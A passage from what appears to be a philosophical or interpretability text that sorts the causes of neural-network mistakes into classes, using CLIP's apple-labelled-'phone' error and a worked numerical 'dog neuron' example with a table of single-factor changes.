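Once researchers have chosen a component, a function, a standard and a contrast case, they can sort the causes of a mistake into the classes that van Eck and Gervais used for the smoking car. Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classifies an apple as a phone when a label with the word "phone" is stuck on it. The label is like the oil leak, because removing it corrects the mistake. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to both images and text. These are probably a common factor, since they contribute to the mistake but may also help CLIP recognise real phones.

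The dog neuron allows a more exact sorting. Suppose its activity is

*a* = max(0, 2*s* + *f* − *n* − 1.5)

where *s* and *f* are signals from earlier neurons that detect snouts and fur, and *n* is the inhibition from the neuron for dim light. The number 1.5 is a threshold, and "max" replaces any negative result with zero. The neuron then adds 2*a* to the logit for "dog".

Suppose a camera photographs the same dog by day and at night. By day, *s* and *f* are both 1 and *n* is 0, so *a* is 1.5 and the neuron adds 3 to the logit. At night, *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.7 and *n* is 1.2. The sum is −0.4, so *a* is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. The table shows what happens if a researcher changes one thing at a time.

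| Change | Added to the logit by day | Added to the logit at night | What the factor affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 | |
| Remove the inhibition | 3.0 | 1.6 | Only the malfunction |
| Lower the threshold to 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | Both |
| Double the neuron's effect on the logit | 6.0 | 0 | Only normal function |
| Ablate a neuron that detects wheels | 3.0 | 0 | Neither |

Doubling the neuron's effect on the logit makes no difference at night because the neuron adds nothing to the logit then. If the inhibition were 0.5 instead of 1.2, the neuron would add 0.6 at night, and doubling its effect would raise this to 1.2, so the doubling would be a common factor.

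A factor's class can also depend on how it is described. The snout signal is a common factor, because the neuron needs it to detect the dog by day, and a strong enough snout signal would make the neuron respond at night too. But the signal weakens from 1 to 0.8 only at night, so this weakening belongs with the malfunction. The same is true of the fur signal. Restoring only one signal to its daytime strength would not make the neuron respond, but restoring both would bring its activity to 0.3, even with the inhibition in place.

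The table covers only photos of dogs, so it counts the inhibition as a factor in the malfunction only. A good dog detector should also stay inactive for photos of foxes, and the inhibition helps it do so at night. If the comparison includes foxes, the inhibition becomes a common factor, because removing it would make the neuron respond to 5% of the foxes. The shelter should probably still remove it, since the network would then make 25 mistakes in 1,000 night photos instead of 200. In a city with 20 dogs for every 980 foxes, keeping the inhibition would be better.
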